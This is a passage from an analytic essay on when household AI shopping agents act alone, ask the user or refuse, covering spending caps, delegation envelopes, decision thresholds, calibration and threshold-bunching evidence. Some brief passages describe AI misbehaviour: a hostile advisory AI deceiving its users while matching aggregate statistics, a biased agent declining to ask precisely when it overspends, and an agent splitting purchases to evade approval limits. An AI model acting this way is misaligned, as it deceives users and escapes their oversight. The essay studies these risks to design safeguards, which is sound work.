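A larger problem is that the user does not know the agent's bias. Herrmann and colleagues point out that the classic models assume a known bias, which is unrealistic for AI. In the cap calculation, if the user guesses wrong and sets the cap at 0.7 when the bias is really 0.1, the loss is 0.015, more than the 0.010 under free choice. If the bias is really 0.5, the loss with the same cap is 0.101, and the user would have done better to fix the amount.

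If the user thinks a bias of 0.1 and a bias of 0.5 are equally likely, the best cap is about 0.64, compared with 0.7 for a known bias of 0.3, the average of the two. The slope of the expected loss contains the average of b², which is 0.13, so the best cap is 1 minus the square root of 0.13. Uncertainty about the bias is therefore a reason to set a somewhat tighter limit, because the loss from overspending rises faster than the bias.

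In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) analyse a more extreme kind of uncertainty, in which an AI that advises on medical treatment may be either helpful or hostile. Checking its reports against known statistics is not enough. If 40% of patients need a treatment, a hostile AI can attribute the need to the wrong patients and still report a total of 40%. The designer can, however, control the share of patients whom the AI can influence. If 25% of patients need the treatment, and the AI sees only an attribute that separates 1% of them from the rest, it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. A larger share lets a helpful AI do more good but also lets a hostile one do more harm.

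A grocery agent is unlikely to be hostile, so planning for the worst case would waste most of its value. But limiting what an agent can do reduces the damage from milder faults. For instance, a household could let a new agent handle only car charging at first and give it no authority over data sharing.

Herrmann and colleagues give a more general reason to delegate by category. They prove that a principal who would let an agent make every possible decision for her must think its values are nearly identical to her own. If she delegates only a narrow class of decisions, she can tolerate much more disagreement. In one of their examples, an agent puts the chance of rain at 60% whenever it is going to rain and at 40% whenever it is not. Someone with no idea about the weather should let this agent decide whether to take a bet on rain, at any odds, even though its forecasts are far too cautious.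 Similarly, an agent with poor judgment about privacy may still be good at charging a car.

Holmström's model also assumes that the delegate knows exactly which action is right. A household agent usually knows more than the user about prices, but less about the user's tastes and plans. Some of its errors will be honest mistakes about what the user wants, and having the agent ask the user is a better remedy for those than lowering the cap.

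### Acting inside an envelope and asking at its edge

Unlike Holmström's delegate, who has nobody to ask, an AI agent can ask its user. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes building this into the agent's limits. It defines a "delegation envelope" as a set of actions that someone has authorised in advance. The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it.

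An action is inside the envelope only if it meets four conditions: it matches what the principal asked for, rests on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted procedure, and falls within the agent's authority. For the curry sauce, this could mean that the household wants a sauce without peanuts, the ingredients list is current, the agent uses the shop's normal checkout, and the price is under $10. A payment limit covers only part of the last condition.

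Armesto and Kolb give the example of an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. If the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200, the agent may hold a fare and draft a notification on its own. If the increase is close to $200, it asks first. It must not buy a ticket or change an international trip without approval.

The formal definition is less complete than the example. It separates actions inside the envelope from those outside but does not set the width of the boundary, so a developer still has to decide whether an increase of $150 is close to $200. Armesto and Kolb also offer a version in which the agent must be more confident that all four conditions hold when the stakes are higher, but they do not specify how confident.

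Actions that an agent is authorized to take individually can be unacceptable together. For example, a company might let an employee draft a payment or approve one, but not both. A household agent might agree to charge the car after 2 a.m. and also to lend a neighbour the parking space with the charger until morning. Either deal is fine alone, but together they leave the car uncharged. The agent therefore has to check each new deal against those it has already made.

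Armesto and Kolb suggest testing an envelope by rewording the instructions and measuring how much the set of permitted actions changes. If "nothing over $10" and "keep it under ten dollars" lead an agent to accept noticeably different deals, its envelope is not stable enough to rely on. Their paper is a conceptual proposal without data, and they have not yet run such tests. Both are executives at a company that develops agent systems.

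The limits on an agent's authority must also be set independently of its own judgment. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines these limits separately from the agent's policy, and treats an action beyond them as a violation and a poor choice within them as a loss. Google's payment protocol only partly meets the independence requirement, because the agent drafts the mandate that the user signs.

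Even good limits will let through some deals that an agent should ask about. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. They want agents to notice when a request breaks no rule but is unclear enough in context to check with a person. For example, a discount on prenatal vitamins might meet every limit set for groceries and still be worth checking.

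However, an agent with a bias may not ask when it should. In the weekly shop example, an agent with a bias of 0.3 and a cap of 0.7 reaches the cap in 60% of weeks. Suppose that the user, when asked, always finds the right amount. If the right amount is 0.9, the agent would like to spend 1.2, and asking gets it closer to that. But if the right amount is 0.5, the agent would like to spend 0.8, and asking would cut its spending from 0.7 to 0.5, so it prefers not to ask. The agent would therefore ask only in the 30% of weeks when the right amount is above the cap, and the user would not hear from it in the weeks when it was spending too much.

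## When one offer should be referred to the user

Suppose a shop offers the household a cheaper curry sauce. The offer suits the user with probability p. If it does, accepting it gains the household g dollars. Otherwise, accepting it loses the household L dollars, counting all the harm, including the price. Asking the user takes c dollars' worth of their attention, and we assume for now that they always answer correctly.

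If the agent accepts without asking, the household's expected gain is pg − (1 − p)L. If the agent asks, the user approves good offers and rejects bad ones, but each request uses attention worth c, so the expected gain is pg − c. If the agent refuses without asking, the gain is 0.

Asking is therefore better than silent acceptance if c is less than (1 − p)L, the loss to expect from going ahead. It is better than silent refusal if c is less than pg, the gain to expect from a question. The agent should ask only if c is below both. Here are three offers that would each gain the household $1.50, with a question costing $1:

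| Chance that the offer suits | Loss if it doesn't | Accept silently | Ask | Refuse silently | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $6 | **$0.75** | $0.35 | $0 | Accept |
| 90% | $20 | −$0.65 | **$0.35** | $0 | Ask |
| 50% | $6 | −$2.25 | −$0.25 | **$0** | Refuse |

In this example, asking the user costs $1 and a good deal is worth $1.50. If the agent is 90% confident that an offer is good, it should accept when a mistake would cost $6, because the expected loss is 60 cents, and ask when a mistake would cost $20, because the expected loss is $2. At 50% confidence, it should decline without asking, because asking would save a good deal only half the time, for an average gain of 75 cents.

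The agent should ask the user when p is between c/g and 1 − c/L. For the $1.50 offers, that range is 67% to 83% if the possible loss is $6, and 67% to 95% if it is $20.

Asking the user can never be worth more than g, the gain from the deal, because the agent can always refuse and give up only that gain. If asking costs $1, the agent should therefore not ask about a 40-cent late charge, however large the possible loss. It should accept if p, the probability that the deal goes well, is above L/(g + L), and otherwise refuse. For a 40-cent gain and a $6 loss, that threshold is about 94%. As the possible loss grows, the agent should refuse more of these very small offers rather than ask the user more often.

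In decision theory, the value of information is the benefit of an answer before subtracting the burden of getting it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues had language models apply it directly. The model estimates what the user might want, considers possible answers to several questions, and asks the best question only if the expected improvement exceeds the burden of asking.

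They compared this method with alternatives, including asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed level. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing an illness, worth 10. When the penalty for asking was small, the method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed confidence level. It matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across all the tests, which also covered flights and vague shopping requests such as "buy a t-shirt". The scores are dated because the models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are far behind today's. But a fixed confidence level would still be wrong for the two 90% offers in the table, whatever the model.

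### The published threshold

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a simpler rule. The agent predicts what a person would decide, estimates the probability p that its prediction is right, and then acts on the prediction or escalates. In the notation used here, escalating costs c and acting costs (1 − p)L on average. The two are equal at p = 1 − c/L, so the agent should escalate when p is lower and act when it is higher. The paper's first theorem shows that this is the only threshold that minimises the expected cost, provided the agent's probabilities are accurate.

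For a $6 loss, the threshold is 83%, so an agent that is 90% sure accepts. For a $20 loss, it is 95%, so the same agent asks. Both answers match the table, as they always will when the real choice is between acting and asking. But the threshold is also 83% for the offer with a 50% chance of suiting the user, so the agent would ask when it should refuse.

The formula goes wrong there because it assumes that every error costs the same. Wrongly accepting the sauce loses the household $6, while wrongly refusing it forgoes only $1.50. The formula should therefore be used twice, with L for acceptances and g for refusals. The agent can then refuse if it is at least 1 − 1/1.50, or 33%, sure that the user would say no, and here it is 50% sure.

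### Reject options and email assistants

Long before AI agents existed, engineers worked on machines that could reject an input instead of guessing. For example, a machine that reads printed characters can reject one that is too smudged to read reliably. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated this as a problem in decision theory, in which the designer assigns a penalty to each outcome and minimises the expected total.

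*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a modern version of Chow's rule for yes-or-no decisions. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the machine should decide yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, decide no when it is below c, and reject in between. This is the household rule with g and L both equal to 1. With c at 0.2, the agent should decide yes at any probability above 80%, so it needn't work out whether it is 88% or 96% sure.

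Chow (1970) also showed, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. For example, raising an agent's threshold from 90% to 91% might make it ask the user about ten more deals. If its probabilities are accurate, about one of those ten is unwanted. Adding up the unwanted deals for each such step up to 100% gives an estimate of all the agent's missed escalations.

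*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied similar reasoning to software that decides whether to help someone. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and started filling in an appointment. Horvitz drew the expected value of each option as a straight line against this probability. The lines cross at two points, where the software should switch from doing nothing to asking and, at a higher probability, from asking to acting. With the household's costs, they cross at c/g and 1 − c/L.

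LookOut let users assign their own values to the outcomes or just set the two thresholds. A household agent could offer the same choice, though a threshold such as "ask me unless you're 90% sure" would treat a $6 mistake the same as a $20 one.

Horvitz also found that people wanted time to read a message before LookOut offered help, so LookOut waited, and it waited longer for longer messages. Waiting can also reduce the attention a question takes. If the user is already looking at the shopping app, a question might take only 20 cents' worth of attention. The agent should then ask about any $1.50 offer with a $6 possible loss if its confidence is between 13% and 97%. That includes both of the $6 offers in the table, which it should handle without asking when a question takes a dollar's worth of attention. So if an offer stays open until the evening, the agent may do best to hold it until then.

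The agent can also use the time to look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) compares the effort of one more search with the chance that the search succeeds, multiplied by the burden of asking the user, which includes the wait for a reply. Checking the user's calendar before a late charge takes almost no effort, and if it settles the matter half the time, it saves 50 cents' worth of attention on average. At 1 a.m. the wait may matter more than the attention, because an offer that expires in ten minutes will be gone before the user wakes up.

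### When the user's answer may be wrong

So far, we have assumed that the user always knows the right answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops this assumption in a model of a small AI that can pass a task to a larger one. As the small AI works, it uses Bayes' rule to update p, the probability that its answer will be correct. The larger AI is right with probability q. If a wrong answer causes a loss of L and asking for help adds c, the expected loss is c + (1 − q)L from passing on the task and (1 − p)L from finishing it alone. When the small AI has no more evidence to gather, it should therefore ask for help if p is below q − c/L.

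If the helper is always right, the confidence threshold for acting without asking is 1 − c/L, or 95% for a $20 loss. The threshold falls to 85% if the helper is right 90% of the time, because it makes sense for the agent to rely more on its own judgment when the advice is worse.

In Shaikh's simulation, the best threshold stayed between 2% and 8% for most of the task and jumped to 75% at the end. It was low before then because waiting one more step did little harm and might bring evidence that settled the question. A household agent with hours left before an offer expires is in a similar position.

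But Shaikh's small AI has to produce an answer, whereas a household agent can refuse the offer. Suppose the user judges good and bad offers equally well and is right with probability q. The expected value of asking is then qpg − (1 − q)(1 − p)L − c. For the offer with a 90% chance of being good and a possible loss of $20, that is 35 cents if the user is always right, 18 cents if the user is right 95% of the time, and a loss of 15 cents at 85%. If the user is right less than about 90% of the time, the agent should refuse without asking. An unreliable user is therefore a reason for this agent to turn down the deal, whereas Shaikh's threshold would suggest going ahead on its own judgment.

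Users are unlikely to judge good and bad offers equally well. A user who taps "yes" without reading is right about every good offer and wrong about every bad one. Asking this user has the same result as accepting the offer without asking, but costs a dollar more.

### When the agent's confidence is wrong

All of these rules depend on calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's second theorem covers an agent whose estimates are all off by the same amount, μ. An agent that overstates its confidence by μ behaves as if its threshold were μ lower. The expected cost rises as μ moves away from zero in either direction.

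Take an agent that is 10 percentage points too confident that offers suit the user. Given an offer with a true chance of 90% and a $20 possible loss, it is certain that the user would agree, so it accepts. The household can expect to lose 65 cents when a question would have gained it 35. An agent that is 10 points too doubtful makes a milder mistake. It puts the 90% offer with a $6 possible loss at 80% and asks, which costs the household 40 cents compared with accepting. (Language models differ widely in both their confidence and the thresholds they apply, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found.)

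According to Shaikh, if an agent uses the right threshold, its extra cost per decision is at most the possible loss, L, times the average error in its probabilities. An average error of 5 percentage points can therefore cost up to 30 cents per offer when the possible loss is $6, and up to $1 when it is $20. Shaikh concludes that developers should improve the probabilities before they refine the decision rule.

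Good calibration on average isn't enough. Suppose the user accepts nine out of ten sauce swaps, and the agent puts every swap at 90%. The agent is perfectly calibrated, but it gives 90% even to the sauce with peanuts. Shaikh recommends the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. This agent scores 0.09, while one that read the labels and always predicted the user's answer with certainty would score 0.

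*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's single rule is no longer the best when the probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class do better. Similarly, a developer who knew an agent was overconfident about parking but not about groceries could set a higher threshold for parking.

When a bad deal could cost a lot, a household makes too few deals to show that the agent is accurate enough to accept without asking. If the loss could be $500, the threshold is 99.8%, so the agent may accept without asking only if fewer than one in 500 such deals would go wrong. To be reasonably sure of that from experience alone, it would need about 1,500 similar deals without a mistake. At 100 offers a month, this would take 15 months even if all the offers were similar.

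### What a money figure misses

A developer can include some features of a deal in L quite easily. For example, L is smaller if the user can undo the deal. Suppose a bad order costs $6, but 75% of the time the user notices it and can cancel it with a dollar's worth of effort. The expected loss from a bad order is then $2.25, and the threshold for acting falls from 83% to 56%. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes the same distinction in an agent's calculation, with one formula for cases in which the user can correct the agent's action and another for cases in which the action is final.

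An agent should also lean towards refusing a deal that can't be undone when the harm is still unclear, because once it is accepted, the user can't reverse it in light of anything learned later. A household that declines to share its purchase history today can usually share it next month, but it can't take back what it has shared. Comparing today's discount with today's expected harm leaves out this benefit of waiting.

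With a new counterparty, the agent has little basis for estimating p or L. Two hundred smooth orders from the usual supermarket are almost no help in judging a seller that opened last week. The agent could choose a low p and a high L to be safe, but those numbers would reflect its caution rather than any evidence about the seller.

When a deal commits other people, the user may be the wrong person to ask. If a neighbour wants the parking space on Saturday, the user might have no plans but may not know that their partner's parents are visiting. The loss would fall on the partner, so an agent that has learned L from the user's complaints may leave that loss out. The agent should ask both of them, or ask the user to check with the partner.

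Health and location data are hard to price because the harm depends on who eventually gets the information. An agent can count the 80 cents it saves on prenatal vitamins but not the harm of an employer learning of a pregnancy. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes a cost for lost privacy in its model of when software should act, but it also sets two limits. The agent may take only actions that the user has authorised, however large the benefit, and it must rule out any action whose chance of causing a severe loss exceeds a fixed threshold.

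In their model, the agent also must not infer permission from the user's behaviour. A user who has accepted ten discounts that involved sharing data is probably willing to accept an eleventh, which raises p, but has not authorised it. If the agent doesn't know whether it has permission, it can ask.

Finally, some decisions belong to the user even if the agent could predict them perfectly. A user may want to choose their partner's birthday present, or decide whether to do a favour for a neighbour they have fallen out with. No value of L captures this, because the expected loss, (1 − p)L, is zero when p is 1. The user values being asked, which amounts to a negative c. Tang and colleagues make the related point that a question can matter for politeness or the relationship even when the answer changes nothing.

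### Categories that always escalate

Developers commonly handle these features by listing situations in which an agent must stop. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build such systems, mentions sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as typical triggers. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before "critical actions", according to the *Operator System Card*. IT Brief UK reported that developers using a later model, GPT-5.4, could set their own confirmation policies based on how much risk they would tolerate.

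A fixed category has an advantage over a price because ordinary code can often check whether a deal involves a new seller or a request for location data, and the result doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. If a developer prices a disclosure at $20, an agent that wrongly puts its confidence at 96% will share the data without asking. The price may also be biased, since a provider that earns commission on data deals has a reason to set it low.

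Categories can easily be too broad, however. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes that a person confirm every irreversible action, even one that appears to follow all the rules. That may suit a company whose agent can delete a database, but a household agent that followed the proposal literally would have to ask about most of its groceries, because food can't be returned once it's eaten. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by both reversibility and potential damage, which would let the agent buy a jar of sauce without asking. It warns that categories that are too coarse block safe actions, and that very fine ones become a burden to maintain.

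Always asking is also wasteful within a well-chosen category. Suppose the household gets ten offers a month to share data, six worth $1 each and four worth $5 each, and the user would accept half of each kind. Asking about all ten costs $10 and gains $13, for a net $3. Asking only about the $5 offers and silently refusing the rest costs $4 and gains $10, for a net $6, and the agent still shares nothing without permission.

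For most sensitive deals, the better rule is therefore to ban the agent from accepting without asking, which leaves it free to ask or refuse. The three-way rule gives the same result if L is set so high that the agent never accepts on its own. The agent then asks if pg is more than c and otherwise refuses. The ban would work for health and location data, for commitments that bind other people, and for new sellers or final deals when the possible loss is more than a few dollars. The agent can decide the rest by price, including most groceries and car charging.

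Decisions that the user wants to make personally are the exception. The agent should ask about these even when it is sure of the answer, because silently refusing an offer would take the decision away from the user just as accepting it would. Only the user can say which decisions these are.

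## How repetition changes the rule

Under the single-offer rule, the agent weighs asking the user a question against what the answer could save on one offer. But many household offers come back every few days, and one answer can sometimes settle all of them, depending on the kind of mistake the agent might be making.

Suppose the agent buys 100 melons, one in ten is bad, and each bad one loses the household 40 cents. The household should expect to lose about $4 and will rarely lose more than $7. These errors are independent, since a bad melon today doesn't make a bad one next week more likely. Asking about one melon can therefore prevent a loss only on that melon.

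Now suppose the agent replaces the usual pasta with the shop's own brand 100 times. There is a 10% chance that the user dislikes all own brands, in which case each swap loses 40 cents. The expected loss is again $4, but the household has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing $40. Every deal of the same kind shares this error, so asking the user once can prevent all of it.

### One question for a whole class of deals

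Let q be the chance that the user objects to the whole class of deals, l the loss on each deal if they do, and N the number of such deals the agent expects to make. If the agent accepts them all without asking, the expected loss is qNl. If it asks once, the user spends attention worth c, and the agent makes none of the deals if the user objects. The agent should therefore ask rather than accept when qNl exceeds c.

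For the pasta, q is 0.1 and l is 40 cents, so the expected loss is 4 cents a deal. A question costs $1. An agent that considers each deal separately will therefore accept every time, even at the hundredth swap. But if it expects more than 25 swaps, asking once costs less than the expected losses. At three swaps a week, it would reach 25 in about two months.

Dividing both sides by N gives ql > c/N, which is the single-offer rule with the attention cost spread over all the deals the answer covers. If the answer covers 100 deals, a $1 question costs one cent per deal.

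The agent must also compare asking with refusing silently, which forgoes (1 − q)Ng on average if a willing user would gain g from each deal. Charging late once gains the user only 40 cents, which is too little to ask about, whatever the possible loss. But charging late 20 times a month gains $8. If the agent thinks the user is as likely to agree as not, refusing every time forgoes $4 a month on average, so the agent should ask about late charging in general.

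Kapoor and Horvitz's *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling* describes a more general version for BusyBody, a program that learned when its user was too busy to be interrupted. Asking the user was itself an interruption, so BusyBody estimated how much better it would handle each future alert with the answer, multiplied this by the number of alerts to come, and subtracted a penalty for asking. To estimate the improvement, it retrained its model once for each possible answer and weighted the results by how likely each answer was. A household agent could use the same method when an answer about pasta also changes its estimates about rice.

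By contrast, the formula that Dong and colleagues gave their language models compares asking with acting now for only a single task. An agent that used it unchanged for pasta would never ask.

### Asking early, and about the right thing

Kapoor and Horvitz point out that a long horizon leads the program to ask a lot at the start. Asking early helps because an answer protects only the deals that come after it. If the agent makes ten pasta swaps before it asks, it has already risked an expected 40 cents, and the answer covers ten fewer deals.

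At the first offer, the agent may not know whether there will be a second. Waiting for three offers before asking risks only 12 cents on average and avoids questions about one-off promotions. The agent could also ask during setup of the mandate, when it already has the user's attention. If a question at setup costs 20 cents, the pasta question recovers that cost after five deals. Forty such questions would cost $8, though, and many would concern offers that never arrive.

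Some evidence suggests that the first few answers are the most useful. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which data they would let an AI assistant share in various invented situations, and built a system to predict their choices. With no earlier answers from a person, the system was right 66.9% of the time. One to four earlier answers improved that by 10.8%, and overall accuracy was 85.1%. The system also used the choices of similar people, which suggests how an agent could estimate q before its user has answered anything. The choices were about data in hypothetical situations, so the numbers may not hold for groceries, where people's tastes could be more or less alike.

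The wording of a question also affects how many purchases the answer covers. The answer to "Can I buy this pasta?" covers one packet, while the answer to "Can I switch pasta brands whenever it saves 20 cents or more?" covers every switch that saves that much. Tang and colleagues build this difference into their model by including a question's effect on later decisions in its value. The agent's record of permissions changes only if the answer grants or withdraws one.

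### When one answer fails to cover the rest

The calculation assumes that the answer is right and applies equally to all N deals. Phone permissions have been a large-scale test of this assumption, because phones commonly prompt the user the first time an app needs a permission and then apply the answer silently.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, recorded how 131 people used their Android phones, for an average of 32 days each. The phones occasionally asked them whether they would have allowed an app's recent access to data. Reusing a person's first answer for each app and permission matched their later answers 84% of the time. (An earlier study led by Wijesekera found that this method failed people's expectations more than half the time.) The failures came from changes in context. For example, someone might let an app use their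 location for a map, and the app could then use it for advertising.

For a household agent, an 84% match would mean 16 wrong decisions in 100, including both acceptances and refusals. Wijesekera and colleagues got better results with software that considered context, such as whether the app was on the screen, and asked the user again only when its confidence was low. It was right about 95% of the time and asked fewer questions. "Late charging" may similarly be too broad a class if the user accepts it before a day at home but not before a long drive.

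*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that must avoid any irreparable mistake. The agent can ask a mentor what to do but never otherwise finds out whether it chose well, much like an agent whose user doesn't look at small deals. The paper proves that, in general, such an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or face near-certain disaster in the worst case.

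The result is much better if answers carry over between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that when the agent reuses the mentor's answer from another situation, the harm is at most proportional to the difference between the two situations. If how the mentor decides is also simple enough to learn, the frequency of the agent's questions can fall towards zero over time while its total risk approaches the mentor's. A household agent could therefore ask when an offer is unlike anything the user has answered before, instead of relying on fixed labels such as "groceries". Approval for one dried pasta probably covers another, but it shouldn't cover a sauce that might contain peanuts.

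### Whether the user would notice anyway

The calculation also assumes that a user who objects would not discover the deals unless the agent asked. If the user would notice and complain after ten swaps, asking saves at most 40 cents (10 × 4 cents), so the agent should not ask.

More generally, suppose an unhappy user has a chance d of noticing each deal. They will notice after 1/d deals on average, so even if the deals continue forever, asking the user saves only ql/d. For the pasta, this is more than $1 only if d is below 4%.

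A fraud case gives a rough idea of how often people react to small losses. According to the *Federal Trade Commission's Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010), a group put more than $10 million in unauthorised charges on over 1.3 million cards. The charges ranged from 20 cents to $10, and the FTC alleged that the group kept them small so that cardholders would miss them or not bother to contest them. IEEE Spectrum reported that cardholders disputed only 78,724 of about 1.35 million charges, or just under 6%.

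If users caught unwanted swaps at that rate, they would notice after about 17 deals, and asking about the pasta would save about 69 cents, so the question would not quite be worth a dollar. But users would probably notice swaps less often than cardholders noticed fraud, because the average fraudulent charge was about $7 and appeared on the statement under an unfamiliar name, while a 40-cent loss inside a grocery order is harder to see. On the other hand, some cardholders must have noticed a charge and let it go, and a user who noticed a swap and let the loss go might still tell the agent to stop.

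### Caps on the running total

A class question helps only if the agent recognises that it has something to ask. Suppose it wrongly puts the chance that the user dislikes own brands at 1%. It will then ask only once it expects 250 swaps. A limit of 20 silent swaps would cap the loss at $8 despite this error.

A limit on each deal doesn't cap the total loss. If an agent may silently risk $5 on a deal and makes 100 deals a month, the household could lose up to $500 a month. That may be far more than the user would have agreed to, even if every deal complies with the limit.

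Amazon ran into this problem with purchases inside children's games. From March 2012, according to a complaint by the FTC (2014), Amazon required a password for any single charge above $20 but allowed any number of smaller charges without one. Later, entering a password once often let a child keep buying for 15 minutes to an hour. One mother reported $358.42 in charges by her daughter, a total that 18 purchases under $20 could reach. A federal court found Amazon liable in April 2016 for billing customers without their express informed consent, according to the National Law Review (2016).

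A cumulative cap can count different things:

| Cap | Example | What it controls well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $60 at risk per month | Total financial loss | Harm with no price, such as lost privacy |
| Count | 30 silent deals per month | The number of decisions nobody sees | Large deals: 30 at $5 still risk $150 |
| Counterparty | $15 at risk with one seller | Repeated or split charges from that seller | One seller using several names |
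| Category | 20 brand swaps before a review | A shared error about one kind of deal | Deals the agent puts in the wrong category |

An amount cap should limit what the household could lose rather than what it spends. Charging the car late earns the household money, so a spending cap would never apply, even though the car could be left without enough power for the morning.

The best cap depends on normal use. If silent deals usually put $40 a month at risk, a $60 cap rarely interrupts the user but limits the risk in an unusual month to $60 instead of $500. A $35 cap would interrupt them nearly every month. When the agent reaches the cap, it can send one summary that groups the deals by class, so the user can stop the pasta swaps without stopping everything else.

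An amount cap and category caps make a good basic combination, since the amount cap limits the total and the category caps catch shared errors early. A separate counterparty cap makes sense for a new seller until the agent has some experience with that seller.

### Small disclosures that add up

Small deals reveal information about the user, and information does not add up the way money does. When the user lends out the parking space on a Tuesday evening, the neighbour learns that the car is away. A grocery delivery slot shows when somebody will be home, and charging the car late at night shows that nobody needs it before dawn. None of these is a data-sharing deal, so a ban on silently sharing data would not stop them.

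Suppose someone wants to know which of the five weekday evenings a household is usually out. There are 32 possible patterns. A deal that reveals the answer for Tuesday leaves 16, and another for Wednesday leaves eight. After deals covering all five evenings, one pattern remains. Each answer may have sold for only a dollar or two, but a burglar could use all five to work out when the home is usually empty.

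Adding up the dollar value of each disclosure would miss this harm, which comes from the combination. The agent needs to record what outsiders could infer from its deals and escalate before the disclosures together reveal a routine. The record should group deals by what they reveal, so that a parking loan and a delivery slot both count as information about when people are at home. It should also cover all recipients together, since companies can combine or sell what they learn.

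A cap on disclosures should not simply reset each month. The household can earn back $60, but a company that learned the household's routine in March still knows it in April. The agent should count only new information toward the cap, though. After the car has charged late 20 times, the power company already knows roughly when it is at home and learns little more from the next charge. Counting every disclosure would eventually stop the household from making a useful deal for almost no gain in privacy.

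### Offers priced just below the threshold

So far, the offers have not depended on the agent's rule. But a seller that knows an agent asks for approval only for charges above $5 has a reason to charge $4.95, or to split a $20 charge into five charges of $4.

A seller can learn the threshold by making offers at different prices and seeing which ones the agent accepts at once and which ones wait for a person. If prices run from 10 cents to $10 in 10-cent steps, about seven offers are enough, because each can halve the remaining range. If a provider gives all its users the same default threshold, a seller needs to find it only once.

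Public purchasing offers the best evidence on how people respond to such limits. Governments usually allow a simpler procedure for contracts below a certain value. If buyers adjust values to avoid the stricter procedure, contracts "bunch" just below the limit. Researchers can compare the number of contracts there with the number expected from the rest of the distribution.

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform of July 2006 that let officials choose which firms to invite to bid on contracts below new limits. Above the limits, any firm could compete. A conference draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), describes data on more than 45,000 contracts worth about $52 billion. Palguta and Pertold sorted contracts into price bands 250,000 koruna wide (about $12,500) and fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from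 the limit to estimate how many contracts to expect near it. The excess just below the limit was 9.4 times the number expected in one band for construction, 3 times for services and 2 times for goods.

The timing supports their explanation. There was no significant excess in 2005, before the reform, and a clear one from 2007 onwards in all three groups. When construction prices changed, the spike stayed at the legal limit. Firms with anonymous owners were three times as likely to win contracts just below that limit, which suggests that some officials wanted to hide who benefited.

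*Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) found the same pattern in Colombia, where the limits depend on each public body's budget and change every January with the minimum wage. Of the contracts within 5% below the limit for small purchases, 86% were there because of the limit. This cluster moved with the limit each year, while the usual clusters at round numbers stayed where they were. In Chile, contracts stopped bunching below one limit after the government abolished it in 2024.

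These studies concern much larger purchases by public bodies, whose own officials, not the sellers, set the estimated values. The officials therefore resemble an agent that avoids asking its user at least as much as a seller that exploits the agent. A shopping agent that scores well for closing deals quickly could learn to split a purchase it would otherwise have to ask about into three small orders. The studies show that people who know a limit and gain by staying under it will often do so, but they don't show how often sellers would bother to learn a household's limit.

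### Lower prices, split deals and later additions

Bunching can help the user. If a seller cuts a price from $5.30 to $4.95 so that the agent doesn't have to ask the user, the household saves 35 cents and the user isn't interrupted. Bunching does harm when a seller raises a $4.20 price to $4.95, or splits a large deal so that the user never sees its total.

Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, similarly distinguish between reducing a contract's value and dividing it into parts. In data on Colombia's national agencies, they found that reductions dominated at the small-purchase limit and splitting seemed to dominate at the larger one. They attribute this to the fact that every extra contract needs its own auction, so splitting is not worth the effort for small sums. Around the lower limit, they found almost no harm to outcomes such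 as the number of bids.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also found little splitting among small purchases. But they could match only 31% of the excess below that limit to contracts missing from the range just above it, so neither splitting nor reduced values explains most of it. They also found more harm, as contracts bunched below the larger limit attracted about 3.5 bidders, compared with 7 for those just above, and got smaller discounts.

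AI agents may face more splitting than the Colombian evidence suggests. Small deals stay whole in Colombia mainly because an official has to run another auction for each part of a split contract. That reason would not apply to a seller whose software can send five charges with almost as little work as one.

A deal can also start below a limit and grow. Colombian law lets buyers increase a contract's value by up to half after awarding it, and 46% of the contracts bunched below the larger limit ended above it. Similarly, a household subscription can start at $4.90 and later rise to $9.90. The agent should treat the increase as a new decision about the full $9.90, not as a $5 change.

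### Linking deals and hiding the threshold

The most direct remedy for splitting is to add related deals together before applying the threshold. Ivars and Olave Cruz looked for split contracts by linking those from the same buyer that were similar in type, date, value and duration. A household agent could link charges by seller, product and week, so five charges of $4 would count as one of $20.

Any test for linking purchases would treat weekly groceries from one supermarket as related, so an agent that only added them up would ask about ordinary shopping. It should compare each total with the household's normal spending there. Sellers can also hide the link between purchases. The group in the card fraud case used more than a hundred fake companies and usually charged each card only once, so a limit per seller would have caught very little. An overall cap and extra caution towards unfamiliar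 sellers would help more.

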